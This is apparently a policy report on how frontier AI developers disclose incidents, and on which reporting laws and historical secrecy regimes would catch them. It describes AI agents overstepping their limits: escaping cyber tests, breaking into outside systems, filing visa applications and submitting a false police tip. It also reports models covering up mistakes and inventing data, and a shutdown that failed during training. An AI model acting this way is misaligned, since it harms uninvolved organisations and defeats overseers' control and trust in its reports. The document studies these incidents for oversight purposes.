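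Anthropic found its first three incidents after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found the incidents a day later. The first scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

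The company then searched more widely and found less serious cases, including the visa applications and the false murder tip. Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the 20 to August 2025, but MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts them all between May and August 2026. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic took more than 400 days to report most of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the Philadelphia police department's dates for the tip.

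All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the company told those affected | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Unknown; Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, after an 84-day delay | About September 24 |
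| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, though one had not responded by July 30 | July 30 |
| Anthropic: fourth cyber incident | January | August | Unknown, but by September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic: first visa application | May | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| Anthropic: 19 more applications | August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

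The next table shows the delays in days. It gives a range where only the month is known, and counts "late September" as September 21–30.

| Incident | From the event to the company's discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From the event to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 7–9 | Unknown | 3–5 for the attack, 8–10 for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | At least 84 |
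| Anthropic: three organizations (earliest case) | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic: fourth cyber incident | 182–242 | At most 39 | 221–251 |
| Anthropic: first visa application | 113–152 | 8–17 | 131–161 |
| Anthropic: 19 more applications | 21–60 | 8–17 | 39–69 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | 72 | 9 | 83 |

The Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic after 81 days and called the delay "unacceptable", but 72 of those days passed before the company found the tip and learned that something had happened. A legal duty to report known incidents could have shortened the delay by at most nine days. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests better.

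The Australian case may be different, because Tom's Hardware doesn't explain when the 84 days began. If they began with the breach, OpenAI may have discovered it late. But if the count started when OpenAI found out, the company waited twelve weeks to tell a foreign government that an AI agent had opened its nonpublic files. That would be the worst known lapse in the table and the strongest argument for a deadline.

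Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Asianet Newsable. He said the company was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand petabytes of agents' logs and work with the organizations affected. That is a fair reason to delay a full explanation, but a weaker one to delay a short warning, which might help the victim find and repair the damage.

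Anthropic's public account on October 9 was less informative than what it told the government. The company had briefed the White House and notified each agency. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it wrote that Claude had submitted "a sensitive form on a real website" but did not name the site. It said it had withheld names at the organizations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A State Department official gave Curi and colleagues the number of visa applications. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the Philadelphia police announced the false tip that morning, before Anthropic published its report.

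### What outside investigators added

The companies have let METR and others check some of their accounts, and those checks turned up new facts. On September 9, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* cited a report that independent investigators had found more rogue activity by OpenAI's agents than the company had disclosed. The agents had communicated through more than ten undisclosed websites. OpenAI may not have known about those sites, but officials who relied on its first account would have underestimated the problem.

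Anthropic had also described its incidents too favorably. On July 30, it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after more analysis. It concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

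Anthropic published this correction without an order from any agency, which counts in favor of voluntary disclosure. The correction also shows why a government shouldn't treat a company's first report as a finding. A company under pressure to publish quickly has to interpret the evidence before it has finished examining it, and it will naturally prefer the more favorable explanation.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's investigators access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with them. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The agreement goes well beyond publishing a report, although Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms.

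### Incidents nobody reported

Even a long or embarrassing list of disclosed incidents can't show what share of incidents companies conceal. If one developer has ten serious incidents and discloses them all, while another has a hundred and discloses ten, the public record shows ten for each. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to look for them, or decided not to disclose them.

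In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) adds that most of the results were not public, though Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from them. Companies run enormous numbers of tests and design some of them to provoke misbehavior. At the 1.5 percent rate in the Opus 5.5 card, a million such tests would produce 15,000 attempted escapes. A large number of unpublished incidents therefore isn't by itself evidence of large-scale concealment, but outsiders can't tell how many of them a government would want to know about.

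Reports may also increase because companies are searching harder. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed, two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

The best evidence against widespread concealment is that Anthropic reported breaches it could probably have kept secret. The two organizations it had reached by July 30 had not detected the activity. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is weaker evidence, because the victim had already gone public and people were trying to find out who was responsible. Anthropic's conduct in July doesn't show what other companies would do, or what Anthropic would do about an incident that threatened a major release.

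Outside investigators could estimate the rate of concealment by examining records that the company didn't select, but a random sample can easily miss rare events. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An investigator who read 30,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 24 percent chance of missing all six. The search needs to be targeted and to cover the right records. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the four it had disclosed. That is reassuring, but an independent search is still needed because the company was checking itself with its own model.

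### Reasons to speak and to stay silent

Competition encourages companies to disclose some things and hide others. After OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic could publish its own incidents and point out how they differed. Its July report listed several differences, including that its models had not exploited a new software flaw to escape. But without a common duty to search, a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts may look more dangerous than a rival that searches none, because it will probably find more to report.

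Liability can also either discourage or encourage disclosure. A public admission can help a regulator or a victim's lawyer. The FTC sent its October demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both publicly disclosed serious incidents, and other developers could easily take that as a reason to say less. However, a company that hides a breach from its victim may face a worse lawsuit if the victim finds out. Once the company tells the victim, it can't count on secrecy, because the victim may announce the incident first, as the Philadelphia police did.

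A company about to sell shares has good reason to disclose known problems first, because investors can sue if its filings mislead them, but it also has reason to fear anything that might lower the share price. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic's October 2026 share-listing papers warned that government bodies might target it selectively with investigations, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff. The company linked this risk to its political engagement and public statements on AI safety, not to its incident reports. Still, a company that expects unfair treatment from officials has less reason to volunteer material they could use against it.

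Anthropic also has an unusual reason to be candid, because it wants the industry to slow down. Its September assessment cited the difficulty of making models safe as a reason to support coordinating the pace of development, and the incidents help make that argument. This motive doesn't make its account less accurate, but a developer that opposes a slowdown would benefit less from publishing the same facts.

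### Ordinary, embarrassing and commercially sensitive facts

Companies readily publish ordinary facts that help them sell or explain a product. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models could do, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses. The government can usually get these facts without compulsion, although it may need the developer's help to judge how reliable test results are.

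Companies also disclose some embarrassing facts. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap affected contractors' conversations with its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other admissions, such as a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI disclosed six cases of concerning behavior by its models in September, including covering up mistakes and inventing data. It also acknowledged that an automatic shutdown had failed during training on September 20, so the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it.

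The two companies have also explained some of their decisions to stop work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company halting outside cyber tests and pausing some higher-risk training. After the failed shutdown, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Officials could learn from these statements that a developer considered its own controls inadequate.

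But the companies chose when to publish and what to emphasize. The Next Web complains that most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with its higher estimate of misalignment risk and passed over the safeguard gap described in the fourth section. An official who needs to know about such a gap while it is still open can't rely on a long report published months later.

Voluntary disclosure is weakest for commercially sensitive facts. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. Competitors could use this information to copy a model or estimate its cost. California's law and several federal bills also base their thresholds on compute, so when companies don't disclose it, outsiders often can't check whether a developer has crossed them.

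Anthropic's August report did reveal an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the company had no plans to release it and so probably had little to lose by disclosing it. A developer would have more to lose by describing a planned training run or a model it hoped to launch before its competitors. Developers might share such information with CAISI in confidence, which neither study could reliably measure. But nothing in the public record suggests that they routinely give the government early notice of their training runs.

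## Which events each reporting rule would catch

The government needs a rule to get early notice of training runs if companies don't routinely provide it. How much officials learn from a rule depends on what triggers a report. Existing laws and proposals mostly use four triggers: the computation used in training, a model's measured abilities, the company's own use of a model, and incidents. A developer can legally avoid each trigger.

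### Training compute

Only a compute threshold can readily trigger a report before a model exists. As of August 2026, only the largest training runs reached 10^26 operations, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The threshold has become a poorer guide to ability, partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released one called R1 in January 2025, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 from a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies these two numbers by six:

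6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10^26. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the original model. An American developer could have built a model as good as R1 without having to notify BIS under the 2024 proposal.

Reasoning models also tend to give better answers when they compute for longer, and a threshold on training does not count that computation. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) adds that a system's abilities depend partly on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. It therefore recommends that the government cover developers instead of individual models.

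The FRONTIER Act's rule on stolen weights covers only "the model weights of a frontier model", which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses its largest model to write training material for a smaller one, then trains the smaller one with 8 × 10^25 operations. The smaller model might be nearly as capable and much cheaper for thieves to run, but the developer wouldn't have to report the theft of its weights. The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) toward this total, but it doesn't mention the computation used to write training material.

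### Measured capability

A capability trigger can cover a dangerous model of any size. The June 2026 order uses a classified test of cyber ability. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act directs Commerce to give "particular weight" to whether a model could do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight.

However, a tester who gives a model poor tools can underestimate its capabilities, and a developer that skips a test may have no result to report, as under the 2023 order. Moran's bill also defines a covered model as one "designated by the Secretary" (U.S. House of Representatives). An unannounced model could qualify if Commerce designated every model above a certain score, but a model Commerce had never heard of would fall outside the law if Commerce named models one at a time.

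Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials have set the June framework's threshold sensibly. ARI's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. A proposal described in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government could adopt both without publishing the test questions.

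### Use inside the company

Some of the most consequential uses of a model may happen before its release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI systems speed up their own development, governments may not recognize new weapons or cyber threats in time to respond. A rule that applied when a company began using a model internally could give officials weeks or months of extra warning.

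Such a rule has to distinguish use from testing, which is difficult when engineers test a coding model by having it write code they need. A developer could plausibly call the first few months of use an extended test. The FRONTIER Act has a related problem. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. Outside contractors could therefore work with a model for months before the developer had to publish the report due at release.

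The FRONTIER Act's revenue test would exempt some laboratories from summarizing the risks of internal use. One could be Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as worth $32 billion and which has said it won't sell a product until it has built a safe superintelligence.

There is less agreement on what a report should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and Mehta (2026) propose categories of information that could go into public system cards or confidential reports to regulators, and consider how to reduce the risks of disclosing each. Confidential reports suit most of this material better. California already requires its Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with "a specific need to know" see reports on internal use, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack.

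### Incidents

Incident reports are the easiest to justify because something has already gone wrong. They require little work when nothing happens, and officials can learn from them about dangers that nobody thought to test for. But if a model could cripple a power grid and has so far caused no problems, its developer has no incident to report. A developer also doesn't break a reporting law by failing to notice an incident.

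Moran's bill would also require developers to report some near misses, if an attack would otherwise have been reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to public safety. A case could qualify if a model gave a criminal working attack instructions and he failed only because he lacked the skill to use them.

### Four cases

The differences between the rules are clearer in particular cases. Imagine an American developer that is big enough to meet the company-wide revenue and spending tests, and whose models Commerce has designated under Moran's bill. In separate cases, it:

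- plans a training run of 10^27 operations, to begin in four months
- loses track of an unreleased model, which leaves a cyber test and breaks into another company's systems, injuring nobody
- uses an unreleased model only to write code and run experiments for its successor
- discovers that outsiders have copied the weights of its best unreleased model, with no injuries so far

The table treats all seven rules as if they were in force and shows whether the developer would owe the government a report.

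| Rule | Planned run | Escape from a test | Internal AI research | Stolen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS's 2024 proposal | Yes: "plans, within six months" | Only if BIS asks: topics "may not be limited to" its list | Only if BIS asks: "ongoing or planned activities" | In its next answers: "ownership and possession of the model weights" |
| June 2026 framework | No: "voluntary" | No: "voluntary" | No: "voluntary" | No: "voluntary" |
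| California SB 53 | No: a plan isn't a "critical safety incident" | Usually no: no "death or bodily injury" | Only a summary of any risk assessment of "internal use" | No: no "death or bodily injury" |
| New York RAISE Act | No: a plan isn't an incident | Probably no, as in California | Probably a similar summary | Probably no, as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | No: a plan isn't a "critical safety incident" | Probably: "loss of control" | Only a summary of risks, "including internal use" | Yes: "exfiltration of, the model weights" |
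| AI Incident Reporting Act | No: the activity must have "occurred" | Probably: "unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges" | Usually no: "when unprompted" | Yes: "theft of, or attempted theft of model weights" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No: nobody is offering the model to others | No: "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | No: nobody is offering the model to others | Probably no: the incidents concern what a system does |

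The answers for New York are tentative because they assume that the amended RAISE Act, which closely resembles California's law, uses nearly the same definitions.

The escape is the hardest case to classify. California's law would require the developer to report it even without an injury if its provision on deceptive models applied. The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't include "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still shut down. Officials should reject that argument, since the model was in someone else's computers without permission, but the bill would be better if it defined the term to include such cases.

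Moran's bill excludes behavior that comes "solely" from a test designed to provoke it, but only if the model isn't in production use and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act in deployment. If a developer told its model to attack a practice target and the model attacked a real company, the developer would probably still have to report the attack, because the test wasn't designed to provoke it.

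The Kill Switch Act might not cover the Hugging Face attack, although Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill exempts "structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a structured test with an unreleased model. A court might decide that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems. Even then, the developer could argue that the bill doesn't apply because it covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and this model was unreleased.

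The words "when unprompted" may defeat much of the purpose of Moran's clause for internal research. Engineers normally give a model its research tasks, so a model might do most of a laboratory's work without ever doing it unprompted. If those two words were deleted, the bill would cover this case if the developer knew or reasonably believed that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious.

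BIS would have been slow to learn of stolen weights. Suppose BIS sent questions on May 1 and the developer answered on May 31. If thieves copied the weights on June 1, BIS might not have asked again until August 1 or received an answer until August 31, three months after the theft.

A law that copied BIS's notice of planned runs and the FRONTIER Act's rule on stolen weights would cover two of the four cases well. It could also cover the escape if it defined loss of control to include unauthorized entry into outside systems, but covering internal research would require a different kind of report.

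### Disclosing how AI builds AI

On October 26, 2026, DiMolfetta reported on ARI's framework for making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. ARI's August blueprint for such disclosure adapts two reports that listed companies file with the SEC: the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K, which is generally due within four business days of an important event.

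Under the blueprint, a developer would have to file if it had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each quarter it would report the share of its computing power that went to autonomous AI work, by category of research. It would also report how often people checked that work, and whether they had the time, information and power to intervene before the company used the results. If there was a material change between quarterly filings, the developer would have to give notice within four business days of discovering it.

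Suppose AI agents chose and ran experiments that used 10 percent of a developer's research computing in spring and 40 percent in summer. That summer, the agents also made 50,000 changes a week to the developer's code, and employees reviewed 500 of them. The developer would report the 40 percent share and a review rate of 1 percent. Regulators would probably want earlier notice of such a large jump, but they would first have to define a "material" change.

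Most of the filing would be confidential, with public summaries only of the part on safety and oversight. ARI would penalize knowingly false statements but not truthful disclosures. It mainly argues that automation could speed up every other danger and advance faster than the government can update its standards. It also thinks the opportunity to set up these reports will shrink as people supervise less of the work.

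The idea has some support elsewhere. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the public should know how much companies automate their research, how they manage the risks, and what has gone wrong. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, OpenAI says it already sees early signs of AI speeding up its own development, and it wants CAISI to measure this.

The Institute for Security and Technology replied to OpenAI that nobody yet has the metrics to do this or certified assessors to apply them. The objection applies to ARI's proposal too. A share of computing power is fairly easy to audit, but it may be a poor measure of progress, because an agent could use thousands of chips on routine experiments while another might need only a few for a brilliant idea. A low review rate can also mislead, because other AI tools may be catching the errors.

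Experts also disagree about whether automated research deserves special attention. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes some observers who see the beginnings of a self-improvement loop and others who see ordinary tools in a process that people still run. People who hold the second view could reasonably doubt that the government needs quarterly reports on automated research. ARI answers that the reports would provide evidence for settling the dispute, which is a good answer given how few companies would have to file.

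*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that companies use the same SEC reports to disclose AI's "material impacts – not abstract capabilities", and that large private companies be brought back into public reporting. A big speed-up in research could easily be material to investors, so the two proposals would sometimes produce the same disclosure. But investors and competitors would also see it.

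Courts are warier of laws that compel companies to state opinions than of laws that compel them to disclose facts. Congress could therefore avoid some litigation by requiring developers to report only the computing shares and review rates, and letting government examiners judge whether human oversight was "meaningful".

### Checking what companies report

The FRONTIER Act's annual auditors would need relevant expertise, and neither they nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. But the auditors would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The value of an audit would depend heavily on the minimum requirements that Commerce would have to set for these frameworks.

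ARI would have the government judge whether a framework was adequate. At first, federal examiners would do all the checking, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. If enough competent private auditors emerged, each type of risk could eventually have two auditors, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay their fees through a government-run fund, which would make it harder for them to punish an auditor by withholding payment.

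Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill would subject the most powerful models to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Inspectors can pursue a particular suspicion faster than an annual auditor can. Moran's bill would let Commerce inspect records, subpoena witnesses and require a company to provide anything it left out of a report. If Commerce doubted a developer's account of a model's escape, it could demand the model's logs and question the engineers under oath. However, a developer that kept few logs could comply and still reveal little. ARI therefore proposes requiring developers to keep internal records and penalizing those that don't.

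Cloud providers' records offer a check that the developer doesn't control. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example took about 69 million chip-hours. If a provider's bills showed that a developer had used 100 million chip-hours on one cluster in six months, and the developer had reported no large run, officials would have good reason to ask how it had used them.

Heavy chip use might have an innocent explanation, because serving customers also takes a lot of computation. Chip-hours alone don't distinguish serving customers from training, though the pattern of traffic between chips might. The cloud provider may also be a major investor in the developer. Some developers own their data centers. In those cases, officials could check equipment purchases, electricity use and satellite images, which would show that a large cluster existed but not what it was computing.

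*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that CAISI help lead a consortium on technology for verifying claims about AI. It also recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than five times the higher of the two published estimates of its current budget.

### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false, but speaking up can cost that employee money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

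Whistleblower laws often protect people who report violations of particular laws, which helps little when dangerous conduct is legal. An engineer who told Congress about the unreleased power-grid model, for instance, might have no violation to report. California protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but mainly those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who noticed an escape by chance might not qualify.

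The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who told federal officials, Congress or their own managers about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract couldn't waive these rights.

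Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, with Lieu as a cosponsor. It went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. The committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote by November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Congress could pass these protections separately from a reporting law, since they require no compute threshold, new agency or regular filings.

Whistleblowers are an unreliable source of routine information. They may misunderstand what they see, and a small, loyal team may have no one willing to speak up. Whistleblowers may also become rarer as AI does more of the research. If AI agents run most experiments and employees examine only 1 percent of the results, the only evidence of a serious problem may be in logs that no employee has read.

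## Precedents for controlling privately developed dangerous knowledge

Private researchers were making discoveries that worried the government long before frontier AI. Since the 1940s, the government has tried to deal with such discoveries through federal laws covering nuclear physics, patents, cryptography, biology and chemistry. The same questions apply to each area: how officials learned that the knowledge existed, who had to act, what happened to people who disobeyed, and how well the system informed officials or kept the knowledge from spreading. Several systems were much better at informing officials than at containing the knowledge.

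### Secret from birth

Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, and the government must already own or control it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for "restricted data", which it defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Such data stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. If the rule covers private work, a physicist who designs a better bomb on her own has created a secret before any official hears of it. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that this theory requires neither a leak nor a decision to classify anything.

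The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science unrestricted. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how senators gave up that approach in early 1946, after revelations of Soviet spying on atomic projects. They had also heard that the Espionage Act didn't clearly cover military information that private persons discovered. Congress let private companies into nuclear power in 1954 but left the secrecy provisions mostly unchanged. Under the 1954 Act, people who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

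The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" and doesn't mention who produced it. In 1947, the Attorney General thought Congress had meant to include private work, but he suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove doubt, which Congress never did. The question hardly mattered while everyone doing such research worked under a government contract or permit.

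Control of privately developed nuclear information became an issue in 1960, when several companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium in small plants that are easy to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff later drafted a rule for "private restricted data". A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so, and the New York City Bar Association called the rule unconstitutional. Companies worried that the Commission would let their trade secrets reach competitors. In 1969, after five years of drafts, the Commission shelved the rule. Its lawyers had been trying to base a new duty on general words in an old statute, and BIS would face much the same difficulty with section 705.

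The Commission used contracts instead. When KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted it in 1969 about using lasers to produce nuclear fusion, the Commission went back to negotiating contracts that bound a company to secrecy rules without paying it. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, the Commission also published a notice in 1972 telling "any person" who demonstrated a way to separate isotopes to inform it. The Commission would then advise that person on classification and further reports.

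The 1954 Act also contained a broader reporting duty. Anyone who made an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to describe it to the Commission or apply for a patent. The deadline was originally 90 days and had become six months by 1980. This duty didn't depend on a contract or an accident. However, an inventor could still fail to recognize what she had found or choose not to report it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the reports.

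### A magazine article and a laser

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials learned of the article before publication partly because the magazine asked the Energy Department to check its accuracy. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

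The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public, so the injunction couldn't keep them from other countries. He refused. But in September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. It never prosecuted anyone, but the magazine spent about $250,000 on its defense.

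Warren found that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad, but he didn't directly discuss whether private ideas could be secret from birth. No appeals court ruled on that question, or on whether the First Amendment allowed the injunction. In the government's own evidence, the Secretary of Defense swore that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of the weapon, confirming to any foreign reader that the article was worth studying.

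In 1980, a congressman suggested that the Energy Department relied more on the threat of the law than on the law itself, and a department lawyer answered that this "may very well be true". Department witnesses also said that merely possessing restricted data wasn't a crime, and that private citizens didn't have to submit it for clearance.

Morland had worked out things the government had already classified. Laser enrichment is a better test of the rule because private researchers developed something new. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began working in 1992 on SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In 1996, USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to develop it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) classified parts of it as restricted data.

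Officials already knew about SILEX because the federal government still owned USEC when USEC bought the rights. The two companies also had good reason to comply, since they needed American approval to build a plant. So no court had to decide whether the government could have stopped an inventor from publishing.

Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) described the Energy Department's classification of privately held information as the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act in over twenty years. The department has used this power sparingly. Although an idea may in theory be secret from birth, under the department's current rules only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide, in writing, that privately generated information is restricted data.

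The secrecy has been only partly effective. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* mentions an open paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that describes the process in some detail. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) reports that another paper explained the physics and estimated how to arrange a plant that could produce material for weapons. Researchers in Russia, India and China were working on related lasers. The engineering details, which may be what a builder most needs, may still be secret.

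The government has had a much better view of the equipment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, a company asked in July 2007 for permission to do laser enrichment research in North Carolina, and applied in June 2009 to build a commercial plant. The Commission must by law inspect such a plant before it operates. Officials could therefore see each stage coming years ahead, regardless of what foreign physicists had read about the technology.

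### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government screen inventions when people apply for patents. Patent Office staff send applications on sensitive subjects to defense agencies for review. If an agency head believes publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (USPTO, 2025). The office can't publish the application or grant a patent while the order lasts. An order runs for one year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

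The mildest orders only restrict exports, while the strictest require the inventor to treat the application as classified. An inventor who defies an order can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors also need permission to file abroad during the first six months, so they can't avoid the review by applying in another country first.

These orders can cover inventions the government neither funded nor owns, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The Patent Office calls orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. The figures through 2024 are the office's, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* and an earlier count for 2018. The 2025 figures are less reliable because they come from *Your patent sucks*, an unofficial transcript of a video about patents.

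| Fiscal year | Orders in effect | New orders | New "John Doe" orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | Unknown | 18 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, but none of the increase came from orders on private inventors. Most of it came from the Navy and Air Force. The Patent Office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than in 2024, its director told Congress (Squires, 2026). The 356 new orders in 2024 were therefore about one for every 1,300 applications that year.

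The screening occupies only a few dozen of the patent office's 10,000 or so employees, according to a former patents commissioner quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The burden on inventors can be greater. The law entitles them to compensation, but the House committee counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, and the government settled few of them promptly. In 2015, two inventors who had sued the Air Force settled for $63,000.

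The system's main weakness is that it covers only what people choose to file. Reviewers never see a discovery that its inventor keeps as a trade secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that companies affected by World War II secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also reduced later invention based on it.

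AI developers have even less reason to file patent applications. In 1950, a Navy patent lawyer offered to give anyone a barrel of secret ship paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, although a patent application for the paint would disclose "the complete story". Similarly, a developer can sell access to its model over the internet without disclosing how it trained the model, so patent screening would miss most of what officials want to know.

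### Cryptographers and the NSA

In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing serious work on codes, a subject the NSA had largely monopolized. The agency feared that foreign governments would learn from this research that their codes were weak, or use it to build stronger ones. In April 1977, two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over such work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive. The officials then said that they "would have to get a law passed", according to a House committee report.

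In July 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that discussing cryptography could break export laws. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. In 1978, the NSA obtained secrecy orders on a device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by four private inventors. Both orders drew unfavorable publicity. The agency withdrew the order on Davida's device because his material had already appeared in print. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called that order a bureaucratic error and set up a committee of senior officials to review such decisions.

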